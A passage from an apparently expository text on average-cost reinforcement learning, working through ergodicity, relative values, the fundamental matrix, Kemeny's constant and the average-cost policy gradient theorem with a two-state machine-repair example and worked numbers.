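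Huang also questions whether a truly continuing task can be ergodic at all. If the chain keeps returning to some state, that state works as a hidden end of an episode, so the task was really episodic. The premise is correct, and the proof of the ergodic theorem uses it, but the conclusion depends on a very broad meaning of "episodic". A server queue that empties from time to time has such a state, but the operator can't make it empty on demand. Returns to a particular state can also be too rare to be useful. Suppose the system consists of 100 independent copies of the machine. All of them are working at once with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about once in three trillion steps, yet the average cost per machine settles as fast as it does for a single machine.

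### Averages over many runs and along one run

The word "ergodic" can also describe a quantity rather than a chain. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many runs at one moment equals its average over time along a single run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, connect the two meanings by proving that costs are ergodic in the long run if the states form an aperiodic chain with a single recurrent class and each cost depends only on the current transition. The average cost over many runs at a late step then equals the average along any one run.

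Their main example of a non-ergodic quantity is a gamble. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and, in each round, stakes a fraction α of its current wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake, and tails takes away 40 percent. A gain here is a negative cost. The expected wealth grows by 5α percent per round, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one is above 100.

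The gap widens with time. After 100 rounds of staking everything, the expected wealth is about 13,000 and the median is about 0.5. A few very lucky runs account for nearly all of the expectation. In a single run, heads and tails come up about equally often, so each pair of rounds multiplies the wealth by about 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and with probability 1 the wealth shrinks toward zero. When Baumann and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, the agents did better than they would have by staking everything, but they still lost money.

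The ergodic theorem doesn't apply because the gain in each round depends on the agent's accumulated wealth. If the state includes wealth, each gain depends only on the current state and the coin, but the distribution of wealth never settles. Baumann and colleagues therefore argue that the average-reward objective would not help, since it takes an expectation before averaging over time and would still favour staking everything.

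This argument is right about the gamble but doesn't carry over to their other example, in which a delivery robot chooses between two routes. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 percent of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. A delivery earns 100 points and each step costs 1, so the direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route is eventually destroyed and earns nothing afterwards, so its long-run average is 0, compared with 4 points per step on the safe route. As in the trap example, the mistake comes from maximizing the expected value of a single trip, which favors the direct route, while maximizing the long-run average favors the safe one.

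Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies. First, the agent can learn a transformation of its wealth whose changes are ergodic, and then optimise those changes. For the gamble, the right transformation is the logarithm, because the change in log-wealth in each round does not depend on current wealth. The expected change is highest at α = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6 percent per round along almost every run. Second, the agent can add an estimate of the growth rate along its own run to the objective. Third, it can train over many successive rounds at a time, so that the training data show the effect of compounding. All three improve on standard training in the gamble, but researchers have so far tested them only on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole.

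Whether an expectation is misleading also depends on whether agents share their results. If a thousand agents pooled their wealth and divided it equally after every round, it would grow by close to 5 percent a round, and staking everything would be sensible. An agent with a single run can't pool its wealth with others, so the expectation can mislead it.

### How plausible ergodicity under every policy is

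Many guarantees for average-cost learning assume that the problem is ergodic. This is reasonable for systems that recover no matter what the learner does. For example, a server that can slow down but never switch off, with a limited waiting line and irregular traffic, will sometimes be empty and sometimes full under any policy.

Ergodicity is hard to defend as a general assumption, and it already fails for the original machine. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems lack the weaker property that some policy leads from any state to any other. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't take off again.

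Theorists make the assumption because it removes much of the exploration problem. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe an ergodic problem as "explorative by itself". Every policy spends a positive share of its time in every state, so the learner gets data about all of them without seeking it out. They measure how rarely a state can be visited by taking the largest value of 1/d_π(s) over all policies and states. If the operator of the original machine must repair with a probability of at least 0.01, this number is 11. With a minimum of 0.001 it is 101, and with no minimum it is infinite. Ergodicity guarantees visits only to states, so the learner still has to try different actions in each one.

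Without some such assumption, no learner can guarantee a good result. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem like the two doors. The learner can find out which door is which only by going through one, and then it can't go back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more generally that if an agent explores enough to become optimal eventually in any computable environment, it will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, unless near-perfect rewards are available forever. For an agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its abilities. Both papers propose letting the agent ask a mentor instead of trying everything itself. Sharma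 and colleagues similarly allow a limited number of human interventions for states that the agent cannot leave.

Some standard definitions of success avoid the difficulty by not counting the mistake: they compare a learner's performance only with the best possible from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that, under such a definition, a learner that has gone through the wrong door is optimal from then on.

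Policy gradient methods can often work even if some policies are not ergodic. Lee and colleagues explain that in a weakly communicating problem, all policies that give every action a positive probability have the same single recurrent class. One run is therefore enough to find the average cost of any such policy, although the time this takes can grow without limit as the policy gets closer to deterministic. Suppose that line X costs 0 per step, line Y costs 1, and the operator switches the machine between them with probability p at each step. The average cost is 0.5 for every p above 0. At p = 0.01, the machine stays on a line for about 100 steps at a time, and a few thousand steps give a rough estimate of the average. At p = 0.0001, it stays for about 10,000 steps, and a run of the same length will probably show an average cost of exactly 0 or exactly 1.

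## Relative values and the fundamental matrix

The average cost ranks policies, but a learner improves a policy by changing what it does in particular states, and there the average is no help. Suppose the machine is broken and the learner repairs it, then goes back to its usual policy of repairing with probability 0.3. The long-run average cost is 0.25. If the learner waits at that first step instead, the long-run average is still 0.25, because a single step has no weight in the limit. Lee and Ryu use the general form of this fact: in a unichain problem the long-run average after any first action is the same constant. (It fails in the two-door problem, where the first action decides where the run stays forever.)

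Repairing is still the better action, since a broken machine keeps costing money until someone mends it. The relative value measures this advantage.

### Adding up the excess cost

For a fixed policy we can drop the subscript π and write P, d and h. The relative value, which appeared earlier in Blackwell's formula, is then

h(s) = E[(c₀ − ρ) + (c₁ − ρ) + (c₂ − ρ) + … | S₀ = s]

The machine's expected cost at step t is the probability that it is broken at that step. Subtracting 0.25 gives the expected excess.

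| Step | Starting in W | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.054 | 0.162 |
| all steps | −0.625 | 1.875 |

Each entry is 0.6 times the one above it, so the sums are −0.25/0.4 = −0.625 and 0.75/0.4 = 1.875. A run that starts with a broken machine therefore costs 2.5 more in total than one that starts with a working machine, apart from a remainder that soon becomes negligible as the run gets longer.

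To compare actions, we also need the relative value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = c(s,a) − ρ + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′)

Repairing the broken machine costs 1 for the current step and leads to W, so Q(B, repair) = 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125. Waiting leads back to B, so Q(B, wait) = 0.75 + 1.875 = 2.625. The long-run average cost is the same after either action, but waiting costs 2.5 more in total.

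For a periodic chain, h is the average of the running totals. Under the overhaul schedule, the running total from a worn part cycles through 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0, so the relative value of a worn part is 1.2. For aperiodic chains, this averaging makes no difference.

### The Poisson equation

The first step from s has an expected excess cost of c(s) − ρ. The run is then in some state s′, and the expected excess from there on is h(s′). Therefore

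h(s) = c(s) − ρ + Σₛ′ P(s,s′) h(s′)

or, for all states at once,

h + ρ1 = c + Ph

where the 1 in ρ1 is the column vector of ones. This is the Poisson equation, which reinforcement learning papers usually call the average-reward (or average-cost) Bellman equation. For state B it reads 1.875 + 0.25 = 1 + 0.3 · (−0.625) + 0.7 · 1.875, and both sides are 2.125.

With n states there are n equations but n + 1 unknowns, because ρ is unknown too. Multiplying the equations from the left by d gives the average cost, ρ = dc, since dP = d and the dh terms cancel. The solution for h is still not unique, because adding the same number to every h(s) adds that number to both sides.

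If the chain has a single recurrent class, any two solutions differ only by a constant. Let g be the difference between two solutions. Then g = Pg, so g = Pᵗg for every t. The averages of the powers of P converge to the matrix 1d, whose rows all equal d, so g = 1(dg), which has the same entry for every state.

A single solution requires an extra condition, and authors choose different ones. The summed excess cost satisfies dh = 0, so the relative values average to zero over the states the chain visits. Gluzman (2022), in *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the fundamental solution. Gluzman also uses a solution that adds up the excess cost only until the run next visits a chosen state, which makes that state's relative value 0. With W as the chosen state, a broken machine stays broken for 3⅓ steps on average, at an excess of 0.75 per step, so its relative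 value is 2.5. Kumar and colleagues instead require the unweighted sum of the relative values to be zero. Unlike dh = 0, which changes with d, this condition is the same for every policy, which makes it convenient for studying how h changes with the policy.

| Condition | h(W) | h(B) |
|---|---|---|
| dh = 0 | −0.625 | 1.875 |
| h(W) = 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| h(W) + h(B) = 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 |

The difference between the states is 2.5 in every row. Only differences matter for choosing actions, so a learner may use any of these conditions as long as it doesn't mix them.

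### The missing inverse

Moving Ph to the left side turns the Poisson equation into (I − P)h = c − ρ1, where I is the identity matrix. It would be natural to multiply by the inverse of I − P, but there isn't one. Each row of P sums to 1, so (I − P)1 = 0, and no inverse can recover a nonzero vector from zero. For the machine,

I − P = [[0.1, −0.1], [−0.3, 0.3]]

and the lower row is −3 times the upper one.

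Discounted problems don't have this difficulty. Solving V = c + γPV requires the inverse of I − γP, and the series I + γP + γ²P² + … converges to it because the entries of the t-th term are at most γᵗ. The entries of this inverse grow without bound as γ approaches 1.

The remedy for the average-cost case is to add 1d. The resulting inverse is the fundamental matrix:

Z = (I − P + 1d)⁻¹

To see that this inverse exists, suppose that (I − P + 1d)x = 0 for some vector x. Multiplying from the left by d gives dx = 0, so the equation reduces to x = Px. By the argument above, all entries of x are then equal, and since their weighted average dx is zero, x is zero. No nonzero vector goes to zero, so the matrix has an inverse. For the machine,

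I − P + 1d = [[0.85, 0.15], [0.45, 0.55]]

Z = [[1.375, −0.375], [−1.125, 2.125]]

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced Z in their 1960 textbook on finite Markov chains. They called it the fundamental matrix because most of the interesting quantities describing a chain can be computed from it, a reason quoted in *On defining Kemeny's constant for non-backtracking random walks* (2025). The gradient of the average cost is one of these quantities, and Baxter and Bartlett write it in closed form using Z.

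For an aperiodic chain, Z is also a sum over time:

Z = I + Σ_{t≥1} (Pᵗ − 1d)

The proof relies on the fact that 1d absorbs P from either side: P1 = 1 and dP = d, so P(1d) = (1d)P = 1d. Also, (1d)(1d) = 1d because the entries of d sum to 1. Multiplying out (P − 1d)(Pᵗ − 1d) therefore gives

Pᵗ⁺¹ − 1d − 1d + 1d = Pᵗ⁺¹ − 1d

By induction, (P − 1d)ᵗ = Pᵗ − 1d for every t ≥ 1. When the chain is aperiodic, Pᵗ approaches 1d at a geometric rate, so the series I + (P − 1d) + (P − 1d)² + … converges. As with any convergent series of powers, its sum is (I − (P − 1d))⁻¹, which is Z.

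At t = 0 the power (P − 1d)⁰ is I, not I − 1d. Subtracting 1d from Z corrects this term and gives Z − 1d = Σ_{t≥0} (Pᵗ − 1d). The vector Pᵗc lists the expected costs at step t, and (1d)c = ρ1, so multiplying by c adds up the excess costs:

h = (Z − 1d)c

For the machine, c = (0, 1), so h is the right-hand column of Z with 0.25 subtracted from each entry, which gives (−0.625, 1.875) as before. Gluzman writes this vector as Z(c − ρ1).

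For the overhaul schedule, the series doesn't converge because the powers of P keep cycling. But the proof that the inverse exists doesn't use aperiodicity, so Z exists and the formula for h still holds.

### Matrices that resemble Z

Several related matrices appear in the literature, sometimes under the same name. Each of them counts visits to states in some way.

The matrix Z − 1d is the deviation matrix. Bini, Hunter and colleagues (2017), in *Why is Kemeny's constant a constant?*, interpret its entry for s and s′ as the expected number of extra visits to s′ over the whole run if it starts in s rather than in a state drawn from d. On the machine it is

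Z − 1d = [[0.625, −0.625], [−1.875, 1.875]]

A run that starts in B has 1.875 more broken steps than a typical run and 1.875 fewer working ones.

The deviation matrix is also the group inverse of A = I − P, which has no ordinary inverse. The group inverse is the only matrix X with AXA = A, XAX = X and AX = XA. The first condition is enough for solving equations such as Poisson's, and Hunter (2012), in *Generalized inverses of Markovian kernels*, classifies all the matrices that satisfy it. Z satisfies the first and third conditions but not the second, because ZAZ = Z − 1d.

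Numerical software usually provides a different substitute, the Moore–Penrose inverse. For the machine it is [[0.5, −1.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], which is not the group inverse. Multiplying this matrix by c − ρ1 gives (−1.25, 1.25), the relative values that sum to zero. Subtracting ρ from the costs is necessary because multiplying the matrix by c alone gives (−1.5, 1.5), which doesn't solve the equation. The group inverse doesn't require this subtraction because it sends constant vectors to zero.

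The discounted resolvent (I − γP)⁻¹ counts visits with weight γᵗ. For the machine at γ = 0.9 it is approximately

(I − 0.9P)⁻¹ = [[8.04, 1.96], [5.87, 4.13]]

Each row sums to 10, the effective horizon. Most of each entry comes from long-run behaviour, given by the matrix 1d/(1−γ). Subtracting that matrix leaves a (B, B) entry of 1.63 at γ = 0.9 and 1.85 at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this entry tends to 1.875, its value in the deviation matrix.

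The absorbing-chain matrix (I − T)⁻¹ belongs to runs that end. Here T contains only the transitions among transient states, and the entries of the inverse are the expected numbers of visits to each transient state before the run leaves them all for good. Suppose that at each broken step there is a probability of 0.1 that the operator scraps the machine, which reduces its probability of staying broken from 0.7 to 0.6. Then

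T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.3, 0.6]]

(I − T)⁻¹ = [[40, 10], [30, 10]]

A machine that starts out working spends an average of 40 steps working and 10 steps broken before it is scrapped. These sums are finite without subtracting anything, because the probability of still being in a transient state falls to zero. Textbooks also call the matrix of these expected counts a fundamental matrix, which can confuse readers who move between episodic and average-cost papers. The discounted resolvent is the special case in which a run ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, so that T = γP.

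### Mixing time and the second eigenvalue

The deviations in the machine's table shrink by a factor of 0.6 per step, and this is a property of its transition matrix:

Pᵗ = 1d + 0.6ᵗ (I − 1d)

The number 0.6 is an eigenvalue of P, meaning that P multiplies some nonzero vector by 0.6. A transition matrix always has the eigenvalue 1, with the vector of ones as an eigenvector. A two-state chain has only one other eigenvalue, 1 − a − b. In a larger chain, the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value after the eigenvalue 1 is called the second eigenvalue, and it determines how fast Pᵗ approaches 1d for large t.

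The mixing time expresses the same idea in steps. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The mixing time t_mix is the smallest t for which the distribution after t steps is within a chosen total variation distance of d, commonly 1/4, from every starting state. From B, the machine's distance from d after t steps is 0.75 · 0.6ᵗ, which is 0.27 after two steps and 0.162 after three, so t_mix = 3.

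In general, the second eigenvalue alone doesn't determine the mixing time. For ergodic chains, Kumar and colleagues state the bound as Cλᵗ with λ below 1, and the constant C, which depends on the chain, can matter as much as λ.

### Kemeny's constant

The mean first passage time m(s,s′) is the expected number of steps until the run first reaches s′ from s. When s′ = s, this is the expected time until the first return, which is 1/d(s). On the machine, m(W,B) = 10 and m(B,W) = 3⅓, while the return times are 1⅓ for W and 4 for B.

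Suppose we draw a target state from d and compute the expected time to reach it. Starting from W, this is 0.75 · 1⅓ + 0.25 · 10 = 3.5. Starting from B, it is 0.75 · 3⅓ + 0.25 · 4 = 3.5. Kemeny and Snell proved that this expected time is the same from every starting state of an irreducible chain with finitely many states. It is now called Kemeny's constant, κ, and it equals the trace of Z (the sum of its diagonal entries), which for the machine is 1.375 + 2.125 = 3.5.

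Snell later offered a prize for an intuitive explanation of why κ doesn't depend on the starting state. Peter Doyle won it with an argument that conditions on the first step. Let K(s) be the expected time from s to the random target. The first step adds 1 to the time, but it may also hit the target, and allowing for this subtracts exactly 1. Therefore K = PK, so K is constant for the same reason g was constant above.

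Bini and colleagues count visits instead. Compare a run that starts in s with one that starts in s′. The run from s has to reach s′ first, which takes m(s,s′) steps, and the chain visits s′ at a rate of d(s′) per step. The run from s therefore misses d(s′) · m(s,s′) visits to s′. On the machine, a run from W misses 0.25 · 10 = 2.5 broken steps compared with a run from B, which is exactly the difference in their relative values. In terms of Z, for different s and s′,

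d(s′) · m(s,s′) = Z(s′,s′) − Z(s,s′)

Summed over all targets s′, this is the same for every starting state s, because every run of n steps makes n visits in total, wherever it starts. In the formula, this follows from every row of Z summing to 1. The sum is κ − 1 without the return to s, which adds d(s) · 1/d(s) = 1. Some papers, including one by Bini and colleagues, omit the return and use κ − 1, so published values can differ by 1.

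The variance of this time depends on the starting state, although the mean does not. Hunter's (2012) survey, *The Role of Kemeny's Constant in Properties of Markov Chains*, gives a formula for the variance in two-state chains. For the machine, the variance is 37.9 from W and 17.9 from B.

The eigenvalues connect κ with the speed of convergence. If the eigenvalues of P are 1, λ₂, …, λₙ, those of Z are 1, 1/(1−λ₂), …, 1/(1−λₙ). The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so

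κ = 1 + 1/(1−λ₂) + … + 1/(1−λₙ)

For the machine this is 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5. An eigenvalue close to 1 makes κ large, but Zhang and Ross note that κ is at most 1 + (n−1)/(1−λ*), where λ* is the absolute value of the second eigenvalue. *Kemeny-based testing for COVID-19* (2020) describes κ as roughly an average over all the ways the chain approaches d, while the second eigenvalue reflects only the slowest. *Kemeny's constant and Braess cliques in graphs* (2026) treats the κ of a random walk on a graph as a measure of how well connected the graph is.

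### A slower machine with the same average cost

Suppose a second machine breaks with probability a = 0.001 per step, and the policy repairs it with probability b = 0.003. Both numbers are a hundredth of what they were, so the shares of time are still (0.75, 0.25) and the average cost is still 0.25. But a working spell now lasts 1,000 steps on average and a broken one 333. The second eigenvalue is 0.996, and

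Z = [[63.25, −62.25], [−186.75, 187.75]]

The trace is κ = 251, and the relative values are h = (−62.5, 187.5), 100 times larger than before. The slow machine is roughly like the original with the operator taking readings 100 times as often. A breakdown lasts the same amount of time but spans 100 times as many steps, each with a cost of 1.

The slow machine is much harder for a learner. Waiting instead of repairing now costs 250 more in total, but spread thinly over a long stretch of the run. Six steps capture 95 percent of the difference between the two actions on the original machine, while the slow one takes 748. The record is also noisier. On the original machine, 1,000 consecutive steps were about as informative as 250 independent observations, but on the slow one they are only as informative as two or three.

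A discount factor that suits the original machine can be far too low for the slow one. At γ = 0.9, the discounted costs of starting in W and in B differ by 2.17 on the original machine, which is 87 percent of the undiscounted difference of 2.5. On the slow machine they differ by 9.65, which is 4 percent of the undiscounted difference of 250. With γ = 0.999, the slow machine's figure is 80 percent.

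### When the measures disagree

On both machines the second eigenvalue, the mixing time and κ rise together. For other chains they can differ enormously.

| Chain | Second eigenvalue (absolute value) | Mixing time | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Slow machine | 0.996 | 275 | 251 |
| Overhaul schedule | 1 | infinite | 3 |
| 100 independent copies of the original machine | 0.6 | 7 | about 10³⁰ |

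The overhaul schedule is periodic, so its distribution never approaches d. But a run reaches each of the other four states within four steps and returns to its own state after five, so the mean time to reach a state drawn from d is 3. Hunter shows that κ is at least (n + 1)/2 for any irreducible chain with n states, and that a pure cycle attains this minimum. Hunter calls κ the "expected time to mixing", where mixing means reaching a state drawn from d. A periodic chain can do this quickly even though its distribution never settles.

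With 100 copies, the state records which machines are broken, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the lower bound alone makes κ enormous. Yet the distribution is close to d after seven steps. In a chain with infinitely many states, κ can be infinite. Bini and colleagues prove that it is for discrete-time chains on 0, 1, 2, … that move at most one place per step, such as the length of a simple queue. A queue of length n needs at least n steps to empty, so there is no limit on how long emptying can take. They conjecture that κ is infinite for every discrete-time chain with infinitely many states.

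A guarantee that contains κ can therefore be very loose for a large system. Zhang and Ross use κ − 1 to bound how far a change of policy can move d, and for the 100 machines that bound is useful only when the change is tiny.

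## The gradient of the average cost

A policy gradient method needs the derivative of the average cost ρ(π_θ) with respect to each parameter θ. Raising the machine's repair probability b changes the fraction of time the machine spends broken but not the cost of a broken step, so the derivative of ρ depends on how the stationary distribution d changes with the parameter.

### Differentiating the long-run shares

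Suppose that each policy has a single recurrent class and that costs depend only on the state, so that ρ = dc with a fixed c. For one parameter, ∇ρ = (∇d)c. With many parameters, the same calculation applies to each of them. Baxter and Bartlett find ∇d by differentiating the equation that defines d, which is d = dP:

∇d = (∇d)P + d(∇P)

(∇d)(I − P) = d(∇P)

Since I − P has no inverse, these equations don't determine ∇d. But the entries of d add up to 1 for every θ, so the entries of ∇d add up to 0, and (∇d)1d is a row of zeros. Adding it to the left side changes nothing except the matrix, which now has the inverse Z:

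(∇d)(I − P + 1d) = d(∇P)

∇d = d(∇P)Z

∇ρ = d(∇P)Zc

On the machine, a higher b moves probability from staying broken to working, so the rows of ∇P are (0, 0) for W and (1, −1) for B. Multiplying by d gives d(∇P) = (0.25, −0.25), and multiplying that by Z gives ∇d = (0.625, −0.625). Only broken steps have a cost, so ∇ρ = −0.625. Differentiating ρ = a/(a + b) directly with respect to b, where a is the probability of a breakdown, gives the same result, −a/(a + b)² = −0.1/0.16 = −0.625.

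For the slow machine, with a = 0.001 and b = 0.003, d and ∇P are the same as before. But the two entries in each column of Z differ by 250 instead of 2.5, so the derivative is −62.5. Direct differentiation gives the same value, −0.001/0.004² = −62.5.

Raising b by 1 percent of its current value lowers the average cost by about 0.0019 on both machines, so the slow machine isn't a hundred times easier to improve. Its b is so small that an increase of 0.01 would more than quadruple it.

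Writing Z as a sum over time shows when the benefit arrives. Each row of P sums to 1 whatever θ is, so each row of ∇P sums to 0 and (∇P)1d = 0. That leaves

∇ρ = d(∇P)c + d(∇P)Pc + d(∇P)P²c + …

On the original machine, the terms −0.25, −0.15, −0.09 and so on are the effects of a changed decision on the cost one, two, three and more steps later. On the slow machine, the terms shrink by only 0.4 percent per step, so the benefit arrives much later.

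Baxter and Bartlett don't expect anyone to compute gradients with this formula, because a problem small enough to make inverting the matrix practical is usually small enough to solve directly for the best policy. They make an exception for problems in which the learner can't see the full state, because those have no tractable exact method.

### The policy gradient theorem

The result is more useful when written in terms of action probabilities. The transition probabilities under the policy are P(s,s′) = Σₐ π(a|s)P(s′|s,a), and only π depends on θ, so ∇P(s,s′) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s)P(s′|s,a). Since Zc = h + ρ1 and the rows of ∇P sum to 0, the constant vector ρ1 drops out and the gradient is d(∇P)h. Any solution h of the Poisson equation gives the same gradient, because solutions differ only by a constant vector.

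If costs depend on the action as well, the expected cost c(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)c(s,a) also changes with θ, and the product rule adds a term d(∇c):

∇ρ = d(∇c) + d(∇P)h = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) [c(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)h(s′)]

The bracket equals Q(s,a) + ρ. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0 and ρ drops out again. What remains is the policy gradient theorem for the average cost, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999 together with a discounted version:

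∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The only decision on the machine is in state B. Raising b makes repairing more likely and waiting less likely by the same amount, so the gradient is 0.25 · (0.125 − 2.625) = −0.625. On the slow machine, waiting costs 250 more than repairing, so the gradient is 0.25 · (−250) = −62.5.

Suppose we add an action cost, a fee of 0.5 for each repair. The average cost rises to 0.2875, and a broken machine's relative value is now 2.875 above a working one's. Repairing costs 0.5 more now and saves 2.875 later, so the gradient is 0.25 · (0.5 − 2.875) = −0.594. Omitting the term d(∇c) would give −0.719 and overstate the benefit of repairs. With a fee of 10, the gradient is zero for every b, because a repair yields ten working steps on average and its fee equals the cost of ten broken steps.

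### Why no derivative of d remains

Since ρ = dc, one might expect ∇d to appear in the final formula, and it doesn't. A shorter derivation shows why. Differentiate the Poisson equation h + ρ1 = c + Ph:

∇h + (∇ρ)1 = ∇c + (∇P)h + P(∇h)

Multiplying from the left by d puts the term d(∇h) on both sides, because dP = d. The term cancels, leaving ∇ρ = d(∇c) + d(∇P)h, which can be computed without ∇d or ∇h.

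A decision affects which state s′ comes next, and h(s′) adds up all the excess cost that follows from being in s′. So h already includes the decision's effect on how much time is later spent in each state, and adding ∇d would count that effect twice.

A run visits each state in proportion to d(s), but it does not directly show how those proportions would change under another policy. The absence of ∇d from the gradient formula therefore helps in estimating the gradient by simulation, as Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) stress in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*.

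Their version of the theorem uses the relative values that count excess cost only until the next visit to a chosen state. The chain must keep revisiting that state under every policy. In the machine example the state has to be B, because W is transient if the operator never repairs. The relative values are then −2.5 for W and 0 for B, and the gradient is 0.25 · (−2.5 − 0) = −0.625, as before.

Marbach and Tsitsiklis also show that, under their assumptions, ρ has bounded first and second derivatives. The equations for d have a unique solution, which Cramer's rule gives as a ratio of determinants, and the assumptions keep the denominator bounded away from zero. For the machine, this ratio is a/(a + b).

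### Comparing two policies exactly

The gradient describes tiny changes of policy. An exact formula covers changes of any size, and researchers call it the performance difference lemma:

ρ(π′) − ρ(π) = Σₛ d_π′(s) Σₐ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q_π(s,a)

The relative values belong to the old policy π, but the shares of time belong to the new policy π′.

To prove it, average Q_π(s,a) over the actions that π′ would choose. By the definition of Q, the result is c_π′(s) − ρ(π) plus the expected value of h_π at the next state under π′. Then average over states with weights d_π′. The costs average to ρ(π′). One more step under π′ leaves d_π′ unchanged, so the last part averages to d_π′h_π, and the total is

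ρ(π′) − ρ(π) + d_π′h_π

By the Poisson equation, averaging Q_π(s,a) over the actions of π instead gives h_π(s). Averaging h_π(s) over states with weights d_π′ then gives d_π′h_π, and subtracting proves the lemma. Zhang and Ross give this proof and also derive the lemma by taking the limit γ → 1 in a discounted version by Kakade and Langford.

Suppose the machine's operator switches from b = 0.3 to always repairing. The new policy leaves the machine broken for 1/11 of the time, so the lemma gives

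(1/11) · 0.7 · (0.125 − 2.625) = −0.159

which is exactly the fall from 0.25 to 0.091. Extrapolating the gradient over the same change gives 0.7 · (−0.625) = −0.4375 and predicts a negative average cost, which is impossible. The gradient weights the decision by the current 25 percent of broken steps, although repairs make broken steps rarer.

Let π′ be the policy at θ + δ. If we divide the lemma by δ and let δ shrink to 0, d_π′ tends to d_π, the difference in action probabilities divided by δ tends to ∇π, and the lemma becomes the policy gradient theorem. Arda and Eryilmaz derive the theorem this way. In their version, the derivative of ρ with respect to π(a|s) is d(s)Q(s,a), up to a constant that is the same for all actions in s. The constant has no effect, because raising the probability of one action must lower that of others.

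The lemma can also show that a new policy is no worse than the old one, even when d_π′ is unknown. If, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average Q_π no higher than the old policy's, then no term of the sum is positive, so the average cost can't rise.

### Discounted visits and the missing weight

If the objective is instead the discounted cost from a given starting distribution, the theorem has the same form with two changes. The discounted action cost Q_γ replaces Q, and the weight of a state is its expected number of discounted visits from the start:

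∇J_γ = Σₛ w_γ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q_γ(s,a), where w_γ(s) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(Sₜ = s)

The gradient therefore depends on where the run starts. The derivatives with respect to b on the original machine, multiplied by 1 − γ, are as follows.

| | Starting in W | Starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | −0.383 | −0.808 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.595 | −0.655 |
| Average cost | −0.625 | −0.625 |

To follow the discounted gradient, a learner has to multiply the data from step t by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, step 500 gets a weight of only 0.0066, and later data have almost no effect on the gradient estimate. Most programs omit this factor and keep the discount only inside Q_γ.

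*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examines the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable-Baselines, a popular software library. All eight leave the factor out, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them points this out. Two make false claims about the gradient their update follows. A third, on the widely used algorithm SAC, says that such updates optimise the average reward, which the work it cites does not establish in general.

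Nota and Thomas also prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example is an episode with two decisions. The learner first either continues, with probability p, or stops. If it continues, it collects a saving of 1 with probability q, and the episode ends. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ for p and θ₂ for q. The update moves θ₁ at rate γp′q and θ₂ at rate pq′, where p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q.

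If these two rates were the partial derivatives of a smooth function, its mixed second derivatives would be equal. Differentiating the rate for θ₁ by θ₂ gives γp′q′, and differentiating the rate for θ₂ by θ₁ gives p′q′. These are equal only if γ = 1. Dropping γᵗ leaves a factor γ in the rate for θ₁ only, whereas the gradient of the discounted saving has it in both rates and the gradient of the undiscounted saving has it in neither.

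Leaving out the factor γᵗ can do real harm. In another example from Nota and Thomas, a single parameter sets the probability of choosing action X rather than Y in every state, and γ is 0, so the learner considers only immediate costs. At the first step X saves 1 and Y costs 1. At the second step X costs 2 and leads to a saving of 100, while Y saves 2 and leads to a cost of 100. Counting only immediate costs, X is better by 2 at the first step and worse by 4 at the second. With the factor γᵗ, the second step would have no weight and the learner would move towards X. Without it, both steps count in full and the learner moves towards always choosing Y. That policy is the worst by both discounted cost and total cost, with a total of 99 compared with −99 for always choosing X. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, and they say that longer episodes produce similar failures when γ is 0.99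 or higher.

Nota and Thomas revised the paper in October 2026 to clarify its scope. The theorem concerns updates summed over an episode, and it shows that such an update is a gradient in some problems but not in others. Methods that drop the factor work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question, especially for episodic tasks.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, offers a partial answer by treating the update as an approximate gradient of the undiscounted total. For episodes of limited length, the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks, the gradient of the undiscounted objective converges to zero. The gradient can also be zero at policies that are not optimal, so the theorem does not prove convergence to the optimal policy, although Nota describes the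 result that way in the conclusion.

### The same omission in an unbroken run

The average cost of an endless run counts every step equally, so its gradient has no factor γᵗ. A learner that omits this factor weights states by d, as the theorem requires. The remaining error comes from using Q_γ in place of Q.

Baxter and Bartlett worked out this error before the dispute began. Differentiating V_γ = c + γPV_γ and multiplying by d gives

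(1 − γ) d(∇V_γ) = γd(∇P)V_γ

The right side is the update that the learner follows, and the left side is the gradient with the shares of time held fixed. The full gradient of the average cost has a second term for the movement of the shares:

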